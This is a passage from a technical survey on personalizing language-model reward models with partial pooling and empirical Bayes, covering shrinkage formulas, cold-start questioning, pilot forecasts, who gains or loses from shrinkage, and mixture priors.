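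The researchers tested Bayesian merging on summaries of radiology reports, image captions and short stories, mostly with language models playing people with different preferences. After 100 comparisons, the simulated people preferred the personalized model to an equal-weight model in 91.7%, 77.1% and 64.3% of decided cases on the three tasks. However, they usually preferred a model built from maximum-likelihood weights, which use the same choice model without the priors. Bayesian merging won only 28.4%, 44.7% and 43.4% of the time against that model. Its weights changed less than the maximum-likelihood weights when the researchers used a different sample of comparisons, but this stability did not lead to better answers.

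The strong prior may be part of the problem. In the radiology task, which has 29 weights, the prior variance of each w/t is about 0.01, equivalent to about 96 units of information. Each comparison adds at most a quarter of a unit about any one weight. By the normal approximation, the pooling weight on a person's own data is at most about 3% after 10 comparisons, 6% after 25 and 21% after 100. After 500 it could reach 57%, and Bayesian merging then won 43.9% of its contests with maximum likelihood on this task. These figures are rough because the prior is far from normal. The prior is not the whole explanation either, because the single most probable weights under the same prior also beat the posterior average on radiology reports.

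This also helps explain the method's interval estimates. In simulations, its 90% intervals for w/t contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The simulations drew the true values from the prior, so intervals based on the prior alone should also contain them about 90% of the time. Shen, Wu and colleagues found that these prior-only intervals had similar coverage and widths. The method's intervals reflect the uncertainty accurately, but 10 to 25 comparisons hardly narrowed them. Changing the prior lowered the coverage in some cases.

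### Asking questions instead of waiting for comparisons

Choosing the right questions helps when a person will answer only a few. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) ask people directly how much they want features such as humor or formal definitions. Their method, CAPE, first learns how these preferences correlate from other people's complete preference profiles. It uses the result as a fixed prior for each new person, updates its estimate of their preferences by Bayes' rule after each answer, and predicts the preferences it has not asked about. This is empirical Bayes, and it mainly pools the correlations between preferences.

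The correlations also determine which question to ask. Suppose tastes for length, tables and humor each have variance 1, length and tables have a correlation of 0.6, and humor is unrelated to either. An exact answer about humor removes 1 unit of variance, while an exact answer about length removes 1 unit for length and another 0.36 for tables, so length is the better first question. CAPE similarly chooses the question expected to reveal the most about the hidden variables behind all of a person's tastes.

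Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social reasoning problems. Each simulated user cared about two to four features, and CAPE could ask five questions from a list of 15. On a scale where a generic answer scores 0 and one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100, CAPE averaged 80.8. Using the population average for everyone, without asking any questions, scored 75.5. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions scored 68.5.

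The correlations mattered more than the choice of questions. Without them, CAPE stayed near the population average however many questions it asked. With them, five random questions closed 21% of the remaining gap to full knowledge, and five well-chosen ones closed 24%. These tests used simulated users, whose preferences are easier to infer than real people's. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real people give noisier, less consistent answers and change their minds, so a single answer should move the estimate less than it does in these tests.

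## When is a separate estimate for each person worth having?

When Bose and colleagues tested CAPE, asking each person five questions raised the score by only about five points out of 100, compared with using the population average for everyone. Whether that gain justifies asking five questions depends on the product. Pooling theory lets us estimate the size of such a gain before collecting the data.

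### The gain in accuracy

The average squared error is τ² with complete pooling and ωv, or (1 − ω)τ², with partial pooling. Individual estimates therefore lower it by

ωτ²

on average. The gain is small when people barely differ, because τ² is small, and also when they have said little, because ω is small. A small τ² hurts twice, since it lowers ω as well.

For example, if τ is 0.1, someone one standard deviation above indifference chooses the longer answer 52.5% of the time. With a noise variance of 4 per observation, the population distribution carries as much weight as 400 observations. A person who has supplied 22 observations gets a pooling weight of about 0.05, and the individual estimate reduces the average error only from 0.01 to 0.0095.

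### An estimate has to change the answer

A more accurate estimate helps Ruth only if it changes the answer she gets. Suppose a developer must choose between two answers, and the average person prefers the first by a margin of m. Without individual estimates, everyone gets the first answer. Person j's difference in reward comes from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, so some people would be better off with the second.

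Partially pooled estimates of that difference vary across people with mean m and standard deviation s = τ√ω. The developer switches a person to the second answer when their estimate is negative, and the expected gain is the size of the negative estimate. Averaged over everyone, including the people who don't switch, the value of having individual estimates is

sφ(m/s) − mΦ(−m/s),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The next table takes τ = 1 and a noise variance of 4 per observation.

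| Observations per person | Pooling weight ω | Value when m = 0 | Value when m = 1 | Value when m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.002 | less than 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.025 | less than 0.001 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.059 | 0.004 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.008 |

The gain in accuracy is the same in every column, but the value for decisions falls quickly as the margin grows. At a margin of 1, only 16% of people would be better off with the second answer, and with full knowledge they gain about half a unit of reward each. A larger margin also reduces the value of imperfect knowledge more than that of full knowledge. A pooling weight of 0.5 gives 71% of the value of full knowledge when the population is evenly split, but only 30% when the margin is 1, because few estimates based on so little data are extreme enough to justify switching.

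Barreto and colleagues make a similar point with choice probabilities. Let p_j be the chance that person j prefers the first answer. If the developer chooses an answer before knowing who is asking, the best achievable success rate is the larger of E[p_j] and 1 − E[p_j]. If the developer chooses afterwards, it is the average of the larger of p_j and 1 − p_j, which can't be lower. The two rates are equal whenever everyone favors the same answer. For example, if half the users choose the first answer 90% of the time and the other half 60%, both groups should get the first answer, so knowing who is asking doesn't raise the success rate even though the groups differ a lot. If the second group's figure is 40% instead, knowing who is asking raises the success rate from 65% to 75%.

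Language models can write many candidate answers, which makes individual estimates more valuable. Suppose the population likes all the candidates equally, each person's deviations from the average are independent across answers, and the difference between any two has a standard deviation of 1. Knowing a person's preferences fully is then worth an average of 0.40 with two candidates, 1.09 with ten and 1.53 with forty. When Barreto and colleagues used reward models to pick from up to 40 answers, simulated users also preferred the personalized model's pick to the pooled model's more often as the number of candidates rose. Real candidates also differ in general quality, so the gains are smaller when one or two are clearly the best.

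### Setting the value against the costs

The values in the table are per answer, but a developer collects each observation only once and can use it for every later answer. Suppose a user will receive 100 more answers, each chosen from two candidates that the population likes equally. The first observation adds about 18 units of reward over those 100 answers. Going from 16 observations to 64 adds 3 units, or about 0.06 per observation. A user who finds each comparison slightly annoying would want to stop long before the estimate is precise.

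With a margin of 1, the second observation adds about four times as much value as the first, because one observation almost never changes the decision. Five questions may therefore help even if a developer tries one and sees no benefit.

Separate models require a lot of training data and storage. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, note that reinforcement learning from human feedback typically needs thousands of judgements per user, and that the developer would then have to maintain a language model for each person. Sharing most of the parameters avoids these demands. Barreto and colleagues' model stores as few as 32 numbers per user on top of a shared network with two billion parameters.

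Those 32 numbers are still personal data. Someone's weights on answers about religion or politics could reveal their views, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, say that deployed systems would need strong privacy safeguards. Barreto and colleagues point out that fitting each user's coefficients takes little computing power, so a phone could do it. The user's comparisons could then stay on the device, although the developer would still need some people's comparisons to learn the features and the population distribution.

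### A theorem about pooling everyone or no one

Partial pooling takes more work than either complete pooling or no pooling. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves that a developer who simply uses the better of those two loses at most a constant factor. Federated learning means training on data that stays on many separate devices, but the theorem is about statistics and applies equally to data in one place.

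Suppose k people each supply about n observations. Let R² be the average squared distance between a person's best parameters and the population average. This corresponds to τ², summed over coefficients. Chen and colleagues measure a method by its excess risk, which is how much higher its expected loss on a person's new data is than the loss from that person's best parameters. Up to constants, they show that:

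- complete pooling has an excess risk of at most R² + 1/(kn);
- no pooling has an excess risk of at most 1/n, whatever R² is;
- no method can guarantee less than min(R², 1/n) + 1/(kn).

Complete pooling matches the lower bound when R² is below about 1/n, and the no-pooling model matches it when R² is above that. One of the two is therefore always "rate-optimal", meaning that no other method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor as the data grow. Chen and colleagues suggest fitting both models and keeping the one with the lower error on test data, so a developer doesn't need to estimate R².

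They also warn against concluding that these two methods are good enough in practice, where the "constants that are omitted in the minimax analysis are crucial". For example, in the normal model for scores, partial pooling halves the error at the boundary, where τ² and v are equal. Halving the error doesn't improve the rate in the theorem, but a developer using separate fits would need twice as many observations from every user to achieve it. Far from the boundary, partial pooling is close to one of the other two methods, and the theorem is a good practical guide.

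The theorem is also less useful when some people supply much more data than others, because its claim that one of the two methods is optimal relies on a lower bound that assumes fairly equal amounts. Suppose τ² is 1, the noise variance is 4, and half of the people have supplied one observation each and the other half 64 each. Complete pooling has an average error of 1, and no pooling has an average error of 2.03. Choosing the better of the two for each person lowers the error to 0.53, and partial pooling lowers it to 0.43 without a cutoff.

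Chen and colleagues prove the lower bound using logistic regression, so it is directly relevant to Bradley–Terry reward models. With d features, the boundary becomes roughly d/n. But the upper bounds require each person's data to determine all of that person's coefficients, which is impossible with 7 comparisons and 4,096 features. For most users of language models, separate fits would have no guarantee unless the model had very few personal coefficients.

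They also analyze a shrinkage method called FedProx, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ_j − μ‖² to each person's loss. Setting λ = 0 gives no pooling, and a very large λ gives complete pooling. Where complete pooling is optimal, their bound for FedProx is generally worse than the bound for complete pooling. They suspect this reflects a limitation of their proof and conjecture that FedProx is optimal. The normal model supports this conjecture, because with the correct variances partial pooling has a lower average error than either extreme.

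### Forecasting the gain from a pilot

A developer can apply the accuracy rule before building anything, provided a small pilot gives estimates of the variances. Raj does this for PEBS, which shrinks each rater's slope and offset toward the population. The predicted fall in squared error is the average over raters of

τ_α² Var_j(r) ω_α,j + τ_β² ω_β,j,

where α marks the slopes, β the offsets, and Var_j(r) is the variance of the rewards of the answers that rater j scored. This is ωτ² for each of the two coefficients. The slope's term includes the variance of the rewards because an error in the slope matters more when rewards vary widely.

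We can roughly check the size of the PRISM forecast by hand. The offsets have a variance of 116 and a typical pooling weight of 0.91, so including them should reduce the squared error by about 105. Complete pooling has a squared error of about 651 (25.52²), so the typical error should fall by about 8%. Raj's full calculation allows for unequal numbers of ratings and includes the slopes.

| Dataset | Predicted fall in error | Observed fall in error |
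|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 8.43% | 8.58% |
| PluriHarms | 8.81% | 8.64% |
| OASST2, by author | 8.37% | 8.33% |
| SHP, by subreddit | 8.00% | 8.00% |
| MultiPref | 17.96% | 0.47% |

The exact match on SHP is weak evidence for the formula, because Raj grouped those data by subreddit (a forum on the website Reddit), and each has so many observations that ω is almost 1 and shrinkage has almost no effect. The other three matches are more informative, but they apply only to a test much like the pilot, in which the missing ratings are scattered among the observed ones. On PRISM, the gain was 7.55% when Raj predicted later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.88% for whole conversations held out of the fit. On OASST2, a different test with different data gave a gain of 1.21%. A forecast for new topics should therefore be lower than the formula gives.

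MultiPref asks people to choose between two answers on a five-point scale, and the normal model describes these responses badly. As Raj says, the gap between prediction and result reveals the problem, but only after someone has fitted and tested the full method. From the prediction alone, a developer would have expected the largest gain of the five. Before trusting the formula, it would be safer to hold out some of the pilot judgements and check that partial pooling predicts them better than complete pooling does.

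Raj also tested whether demographic groups could replace individual estimates, which would avoid asking people for ratings. Of six characteristics, including age, region and education, only gender had a statistically reliable relationship with the offsets, and it explained 1.8% of their variance. None reliably predicted the slopes. A separate calibration for each demographic group would therefore capture very little of the gain on PRISM.

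### Why shrinkage can lose with three ratings

Raj varied the number of ratings per person to find out when personal calibration helps. PEBS beat complete pooling from five ratings onward but did worse with about three. Fitting a separate line for each person required 20 ratings per person to match complete pooling. Raj recommends complete pooling until a person has given five ratings.

Raj attributes the loss at three ratings to the trade-off between bias and variance in the pooling weight. But the correct weight never does worse than complete pooling on average, so the estimated weights were probably wrong. Putting a weight of w on a person's own estimate instead of 0 changes the average squared error by

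w²(τ² + v) − 2wτ²,

which is positive only if w is more than 2ω. When the correct weight is 0.2, any weight above 0.4 makes predictions worse than ignoring the person's data. With τ² = 1 and v = 4, this happens if the analyst's estimate of τ² exceeds 2.67. Underestimating v has the same effect. Once ω reaches 0.5, no weight between 0 and 1 can do worse than complete pooling, so mistakes in the variances can cause this kind of loss only when people have supplied little data.

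Three ratings per person are particularly bad for PEBS because it fits a line to them. If the three answers have nearly equal rewards, the fitted slope can take almost any value. A few such people can dominate both the observed variance of the slopes and the sampling variance that PEBS subtracts from it to estimate τ². If rewards are normally distributed, the expected sampling variance of the slope is infinite with three ratings and finite with four. When the estimate of τ² is far too high, PEBS gives noisy slopes too much weight. A negative estimate does little harm because PEBS then pools completely.

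Unstable slopes may also explain why separate lines took 20 ratings to break even. Fitting two coefficients adds a squared error of roughly 2σ²/n, or 1,104/n on PRISM, while using the population's offset for everyone adds at least 116. Separate lines should therefore have broken even by about ten ratings, but the formula assumes that each person's answers have a typical spread of rewards.

Five ratings is therefore not a general threshold. A developer could make shrinkage safer for newcomers by estimating the variances from people with long rating histories and then holding those variances fixed. Shrinking only the offset until a person has rated a wider range of answers would also help.

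### Pooled and separate models on preference data

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, most of them using Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, on three datasets. Only one dataset, drawn from Reddit TL;DR, contains human judgements. It covers the five annotators who had judged the most pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. In P-SOUPS, language models simulate users with opposing tastes for expertise, detail and style. In PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models serve as the users.

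The table shows complete pooling, a separate model for each user, and a shared model by Li, Lipton and Leqi that learns a vector for each user. The shared model is trained to predict both what each user prefers and what a generic user prefers, with a fixed weight on each objective.

| Dataset | Comparisons on which any users disagree | Training samples | Complete pooling | Separate models | Shared model |
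|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 1,000 | 50% | 74% | 55% |
| | | 50,000 | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 1,000 | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| | | 100,000 | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 1,000 | 59% | 56% | 57% |
| | | 35,000 | 64% | 62% | 68% |

The results mostly follow the accuracy rule. Separate models helped a lot on P-SOUPS, where the pooled model did no better than chance for the same reason that it failed Ruth and Omar. For the human annotators, separate models did worse than complete pooling at both sample sizes in the table, though they were one point ahead at 10,000 samples. An existing reward model with no training on these annotators scored 65%, better than either the separate or the pooled models.

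However, the amount of disagreement alone doesn't show how much separate models will help. On TL;DR, at least 30% of the annotators differed from the majority in 27% of comparisons. On PersonalLLM, that much disagreement occurred in only 16% of comparisons, yet separate models helped far more. This is probably because PersonalLLM's simulated users never contradict themselves, so all of their disagreement reflects taste, while some of the human disagreement is noise. Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgements with which to measure that noise. The average gain also hides how unevenly users benefit, since about half of the gain from separate models on PersonalLLM comes from one user who usually disagrees with the majority.

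The shared model's 55% on P-SOUPS shows that sharing information does not guarantee sensible pooling. With 1,000 samples, it did much worse than separate models on a dataset where everyone disagreed about everything. Partial pooling with a good estimate of τ² would have relied mainly on each person's own data because people differed so much. The shared model can't adjust in this way because the mixture in its objective is fixed.

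These are also easy conditions for separate models, because even the smallest training size provides many more comparisons per user than the medians of 7 and 22 in the benchmark by Ryan and colleagues. Dong and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by giving each new PersonalLLM user 30 comparisons. Training the pooled model further on those 30 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 71%. Group preference optimization, which learns from existing users how to infer a new user's preferences from a few examples, reached 83%. A separate model trained on the full dataset reached 85%, so data from other people supplied most of the information needed to predict a new user's preferences. On P-SOUPS, however, group preference optimization never got above 51%.

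Switching to a better general reward model may be an easier improvement than any of these. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers written by a language model, in which one answer meets a particular user's stated needs and the other neglects them. Without any information about the user, Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. Variational preference learning, which Ma and colleagues fine-tuned from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 58% to 67%. A general reward model of the same size from the Skywork family scored 67% to 72%.

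The pairs favor general models somewhat, because human judges also rated the neglectful answers less helpful, at about 4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.9. The benchmark also has only one question per user, so the personalized methods could not use a history of that user's comparisons. Still, a developer with a weak reward model should probably replace it before estimating individual users' tastes.

### How the comparison changes as answers accumulate

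Barreto and colleagues varied how much their simulated users disagreed. Each user likes or dislikes each of 13 features of an answer, such as its length or the number of adverbs, with probability p of liking each one. Users disagree most at p = 0.5 and become alike as p approaches 1. The pooled model improved steadily as users became more alike. The personalized model learns shared features and then fits each user's coefficients by logistic regression. With at least 32 learned features, it did almost equally well at every level of disagreement. Personalization therefore helped mostly because the pooled model did badly when users disagreed.

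With p = 0.7, the pooled model predicted new users' choices with 62.6% accuracy.

| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy of the personalized model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The personalized model did worse than a model that ignored the user until it had somewhere between five and ten comparisons from that user. Its logistic regression has no penalty for departing from the population average, so in effect it does no pooling beyond using a small set of shared features. Partial pooling should avoid most of that loss. Starting from the average user's coefficients would have given roughly the pooled model's accuracy with no comparisons from the user.

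When Barreto and colleagues refitted only the last layer of the pooled model to ten comparisons from each user, accuracy stayed at about 63%. They take this as a sign that training on pooled data had not kept the features people disagree about. That is plausible, but ten comparisons would have been too few to fit the layer's 1,024 coefficients per user even with the right features.

Another test used existing reward models, trained on human judgements, as simulated users. After 50 comparisons, the personalized model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. However, Barreto and colleagues had first removed every comparison on which two or fewer simulated users disagreed with the majority. Those comparisons have large population margins, so an individual estimate is worth almost nothing there, and the average gain in ordinary use would be smaller.

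Shenfeld and colleagues use nearly the same model and compare it with complete pooling and with separate models as a new user answers more questions. In one of their two datasets, language models simulate 84 users, each with two traits such as a taste for concise responses. The other uses PRISM's prompts and responses, but few PRISM participants judged the same responses, so the researchers had language models simulate the participants and produce extra judgements. On both datasets, the shared-structure model overtook complete pooling after about five answers. With fewer than ten, it was 10% to 15% better at predicting choices. Separate models did poorly throughout and needed about 25 times as many answers to match it.

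Shenfeld and colleagues penalize each user's coefficients, which is equivalent to assuming a normal population distribution centered on zero instead of on the average user. The model therefore predicts 50% for every choice by someone who has answered nothing, and loses the advantage partial pooling has at the start. They compensate by choosing informative questions. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones.

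The gains flattened quickly after that. Judged by a language model, the personalized answers beat the original model's answers 77% of the time after 5 comparisons, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. Asking people what they want also worked fairly well. On PRISM, answers based on the instructions participants had written for their ideal assistant won 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the personalized model after five comparisons. A developer who considers comparisons too intrusive could therefore get part of the benefit by asking each person once for written instructions. These judgements were simulated, however, and may not reflect what the participants would have chosen.

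Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices to train the model and another 15 between a standard answer from GPT-4o and a version rewritten to suit them. They chose the rewritten version 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the individual estimates helped. If most of the volunteers liked shorter answers than GPT-4o usually gives, one rewriting rule for all of them would have won too. Also showing each volunteer an answer rewritten for the average volunteer would have shown whether the individual estimates added anything. Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back PRISM participants and compared individual training with training on everyone's ratings. They found only marginal gains from individual training.

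### What the other users have to provide

A shared model depends on the variety of people it learned from. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a reward model's loss on its training data and its loss in the whole population. With k raters who each judge n comparisons, the gap is at most about

√( 2g (W/n + B) / k ),

where W is how much the loss varies within a person, B is how much the average loss varies between people, and g depends on how confident we want to be. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first term. With a fixed number of raters, some uncertainty about the population remains however much each of them contributes.

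For a fixed total number of comparisons, this bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person. Collecting data that way would be a mistake for partial pooling, because one comparison per person generally can't separate taste from noise. The bound describes how well the training data represent the population for a model that has already been chosen, not whether the data are enough to learn anyone's tastes. Once each rater is making a few comparisons, the bound is a good reason to recruit more raters.

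In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks when a system can learn the shared features and everyone's coefficients together. Kang measures regret, the total reward that users lose by not getting their best answer. Under ideal conditions regret is bounded, meaning that it eventually stops growing. Kang proves that this depends on users being diverse in a particular way. If the system has the shared features slightly wrong, in a way that would change someone's best answer, users' coefficients must vary enough for the error to change their rewards, on average, by an amount that their choices can reveal. When this condition holds, a simple method that always acts on its current best estimates achieves bounded regret. Otherwise, regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions for every method in a broad class.

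For example, if all the users care about length and none about humor, their choices cannot correct a badly learned humor feature. This doesn't harm those users, but it does harm a new user who cares about humor. Kang's theorem does not cover new users because it assumes a fixed set of users. It also assumes that each user's best answer beats the alternatives by some minimum margin, which excludes the close comparisons that take the most data to get right.

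Diversity therefore raises τ², which makes individual estimates more valuable, and also reveals the features needed to make them. Kang offers the theorem partly to help explain conflicting experiments, some of which found that models without personalization do as well or better. The theorem's condition may account for some of these failures of personalization, but Dong and colleagues' results for TL;DR suggest that others occurred simply because the annotators agreed on most of what could be predicted.

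## Who is made worse off by shrinkage, and what if the population model is wrong?

If the population distribution is right, partial pooling has a lower average error than either complete pooling or using each person's data alone. It still makes some people worse off, and who they are depends on which of those two alternatives it is compared with.

### Who gains and who loses

Let δ = θ_j − μ be the distance between a person's true taste and the population mean. In the normal model for scores, the expected squared error of that person's partially pooled estimate is

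ω²v + (1 − ω)²δ².

This is the earlier formula for the average error, with the person's own δ² in place of τ². Their own data alone would give an error of v, and complete pooling would give δ². Comparing these and substituting ω = τ²/(τ² + v) gives two conditions:

- partial pooling beats the person's own data when δ² < 2τ² + v;
- partial pooling beats complete pooling when δ² > ωv/(2 − ω).

The next table shows how many people meet each condition if tastes are normally distributed, the between-person variance is 1 and the noise variance is 4 per observation.

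| Observations per person | Better than own data alone | Better than complete pooling | Better than both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 51% | 49% |
| 4 | 92% | 56% | 48% |
| 16 | 87% | 68% | 55% |
| 64 | 85% | 81% | 66% |

With four observations, where τ² and v both equal 1, 44% of people would be better off with the population mean than with partial pooling, because their tastes are close to average and their own data mostly add noise. Another 8% have unusual tastes and would be better off with only their own data. Someone exactly at the mean has an error of 0.25 under partial pooling instead of 0 under complete pooling, and nobody can lose more than that relative to complete pooling. Someone three standard deviations away has an error of 2.5 instead of the 1 they would have with only their own data, and that loss keeps growing with distance.

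On PRISM, Raj found that PEBS predicted held-out scores better than complete pooling for 71.9% of raters and worse for 28.1%. Applying the condition above to the offsets predicts that 77% of raters with the average number of scores, 46, will gain. The observed share should be somewhat lower because many raters gave fewer scores and chance affects each rater's held-out error. PEBS also predicted better than separate lines for 77.3% of raters, compared with the 85% predicted by the same calculation.

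The 28.1% figure comes from comparing PEBS with complete pooling, which is worse for extreme raters than PEBS is. In theory, most of the people PEBS hurts by this measure are therefore close to average, although Raj presents the figure as the harm shrinkage does to rare raters with extreme tastes. Any harm to unusual raters would show up in the comparison with separate lines, where at most 22.7% did worse with PEBS.

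### Unusual people who give little data

A person's estimate is biased toward the mean by (1 − ω)δ, so the bias is largest for people who are far from average and have supplied little data. Under the table's assumptions, someone two standard deviations from the mean has a bias of 1.6 after one observation, 1.0 after four and 0.4 after sixteen.

After one observation, this person still does better with shrinkage than with their own data alone, because a single observation is so noisy. The two methods do equally well at two observations, and after that the person's own data would do better. We can't tell this in advance, though, because two observations are too few to show that someone is unusual.

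Bias also remains when estimates are averaged over a group, while noise largely cancels out. If a thousand people all have a true taste of 2 and have each supplied one observation, bias moves all their estimates the same way, and their average estimate is 0.4. A developer who used these estimates to count users with unusual tastes would find far too few.

Raj points out that people who supply few ratings may come disproportionately from underrepresented populations, and recommends an audit when decisions depend on raters with extreme tastes. An auditor could take people with long rating histories, use half of each history to find those with unusual tastes, and hide most of the other half. Shrinkage would then be applied to the few ratings left in that second half and judged by how well it predicts the hidden ones. Some people seem unusual only by chance, so using the same ratings to choose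 people and to test them would make shrinkage look better or worse than it is.

Dong and colleagues report that the completely pooled reward model failed to capture the preferences of the one user in PersonalLLM who usually disagrees with the majority. A separate model succeeded, and the shared model, which had the best average accuracy, was only partly successful.

### Limiting how far an estimate can move

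Before their baseball study, Efron and Morris proposed a compromise between shrinkage and separate estimates. Their limited-translation estimators shrink everyone as usual but never move an estimate more than a fixed distance from the person's own data. If the limit is D standard errors, an estimate that shrinkage would move further stops at y_j ± D√v.

The limit bounds the harm to any one person, however unusual they are. For someone very far from the mean, shrinkage nearly always reaches the limit, so their expected error is about v(1 + D²). With D = 1, that is twice the expected error of an estimate from their data alone.

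The limit raises average error only slightly because few people reach it. With τ² = v = 1 and a normal population, setting D = 1 raises the average error from 0.50 to 0.53, compared with 1 for separate estimates. The error falls from 4.25 to about 2 for someone four standard deviations from the mean, but only from 1.25 to 1.23 for someone two standard deviations away. This limit therefore protects extreme individuals but does little for a moderately unusual minority.

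*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports that limiting shrinkage to one standard error in the baseball data would give up about 10% of the advantage of full shrinkage. The limit raises the prediction for Roberto Clemente from 0.294 to 0.334, much closer to the 0.346 he went on to hit. Efron and Morris also tried a tighter limit of 0.68 standard errors, which reduced the worst-case risk for a single player from 4.60 times that of a separate estimate to 1.52 times and kept 80% of the savings.

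Limiting shrinkage can also make a prediction worse by preventing a needed correction. Thurman Munson's poor start was mostly bad luck, and every method underestimated him. The prediction for him was off by 1.08 standard errors with full shrinkage and 1.49 with the tighter limit.

Limiting how far shrinkage can move a person's estimate has two problems in reward modeling. The limit is measured in standard errors, so it allows large movements for people who have given little data, who also have the largest bias. And with comparisons, a person who always picks the longer answer has an infinite separate estimate, so every finite estimate is infinitely far from it. A better population distribution can help with the second problem, and with some errors that no limit would correct.

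### Opposed groups and heavy tails

If half of the population is like Ruth and half like Omar, the population mean is 0, a taste that nobody has. A normal population distribution makes 0 the most likely taste and pulls the estimates for both of them toward it. Rossi and Allenby warn that this can shrink individual estimates so much that it hides the two groups.

They recommend a mixture of normal distributions. Each component g has a share π_g of the population and its own mean and variance. For scores, the estimate becomes

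Σ_g P(g | y_j) [ μ_g + ω_g (y_j − μ_g) ],

where P(g | y_j) is the probability that the person belongs to component g, given their data. People still move toward a mean, but mostly toward the mean of the group they resemble.

The simplest mixture has two types, with tastes of exactly 1 and −1. If Ruth chooses the longer answer four times out of five, the odds that she is the first type are e³, or about 20 to 1, and her estimate is 0.91, compared with 0.68 under the normal distribution. Averaged over her possible choices, the mixture reduces her squared error after five comparisons only from 0.43 to 0.38, because a misleading set of choices can place her firmly in the wrong group. After twenty comparisons, it reduces the error from 0.18 to 0.04. Before any comparisons, both methods estimate 0, so the mixture can't improve the first answer she gets.

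Real groups are not this uniform. Rossi and Allenby note that a distribution with only a few possible tastes can never represent someone outside their range, so they prefer components with some spread. The analyst must also choose how many components to use. *Mixture polarization in inter-rater agreement analysis* (2023), a study of raters, addresses this with a Dirichlet process mixture, a prior that allows any number of components and infers from the data how many matter.

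Assuming the wrong shape for the population distribution distorts population averages less than individual estimates. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices between vehicles, with tastes drawn from three separate clusters. A hierarchical Bayes logit recovered the average tastes reasonably well but got the shape of the distribution wrong. An accurate estimate of μ is therefore no evidence that a normal distribution suits the people whose estimates are being shrunk.

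Polarized choices also don't prove that tastes have two peaks. In *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024) estimated how much peer support each of 296 people would need to see before backing an energy policy. For one policy, most estimates were either 0% (the person would back it anyway) or 100% (the person never would). But the researchers had raised estimates below 0% to 0% and lowered those above 100% to 100%, so tastes with a single broad peak could also have produced this pattern. A developer should look for groups in the taste coefficients rather than in the choices.

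A population can also have a single peak but more extreme people than a normal distribution allows. Rossi and Allenby explain that the normal distribution's thin tails cause outliers to be shrunk strongly even when its variance is large. Adding a second normal component with a large variance makes the tails heavier. Suppose 95% of people come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and 5% from one with variance 9, both with mean 0, and each person's data have a sampling variance of 1. An observed taste of 1 shrinks to 0.51, but an observed taste of 6 shrinks only to 5.3. A single normal distribution with the same overall variance would give 0.58 and 3.5. The heavy tail works much like a limit on how far an estimate can move, and the data determine where it takes effect.

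### When people who give more data have different tastes

The usual shrinkage formula assumes that a person's tastes are unrelated to the precision of their data. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) calls this prior independence. The assumption fails if, for instance, heavy users of a chatbot want shorter answers than occasional users do.

Suppose half of the users have each given 64 ratings and have an average taste for length of −0.5, while the other half have each given one rating and average 0.5. PEBS computes the population mean by weighting people by the precision of their own estimates. Here the heavy users would almost entirely determine the mean, which would be −0.48. With a pooling weight of 0.2, the occasional users' estimates would average −0.29, implying that they prefer short answers when on average they prefer long ones. Morris's weights,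 which include τ², reduce the problem but still give a mean of −0.32.

*Shrink Responsibly* (2026), which discusses empirical Bayes in economics, recommends letting the population mean and variance depend on the standard error. The simplest version sorts people into bins by standard error and estimates a mean and variance for each bin. Estimates for people with little data then move toward the mean of others with little data, and they move less if the people in that bin differ more from one another. According to the paper, letting the mean vary will probably matter more in practice, because there is often a reason for precision to be related to the average and less often a reason for it to be related to the spread.

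In a live product, the number of ratings is an imperfect guide to how heavily someone uses it, because everyone starts with none. A bin of people with three ratings mixes occasional users with heavy users who have just joined. The developer could check whether this matters by comparing the first few ratings of people who stayed with those of people who left.

Comparison data break the assumption even if everyone answers the same questions, because people with strong tastes choose predictably, which makes estimates based only on their own choices less precise. The mixed logit likelihood accounts for this automatically, but a two-step method that estimates each person's taste and then shrinks it does not.

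### Tastes that change

A fixed θ_j also assumes that people's preferences stay the same. In a time-ordered test on PRISM, Raj fitted PEBS to the first 80% of the ratings and predicted the rest. The gain was 7.55%, with a 95% interval from 6.8% to 8.7%. This interval includes the gain from a random split, so the calibration held up well over the period of the data. But PRISM participants spent about 70 minutes on the whole task on average, so the test provides little evidence about whether an estimate would still be good months later.

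If tastes do change, old data should count for less. Suppose a person's difference from the population mean has a correlation of ρ from one month to the next, and the spread across people stays the same. The best weight for an estimate based on data k months old is then ρ^k ω, where ω is the weight on fresh data. If ρ is 0.9 and ω is 0.8, the weight on year-old data is 0.23, so someone who returns after a year away would start close to the population mean again.

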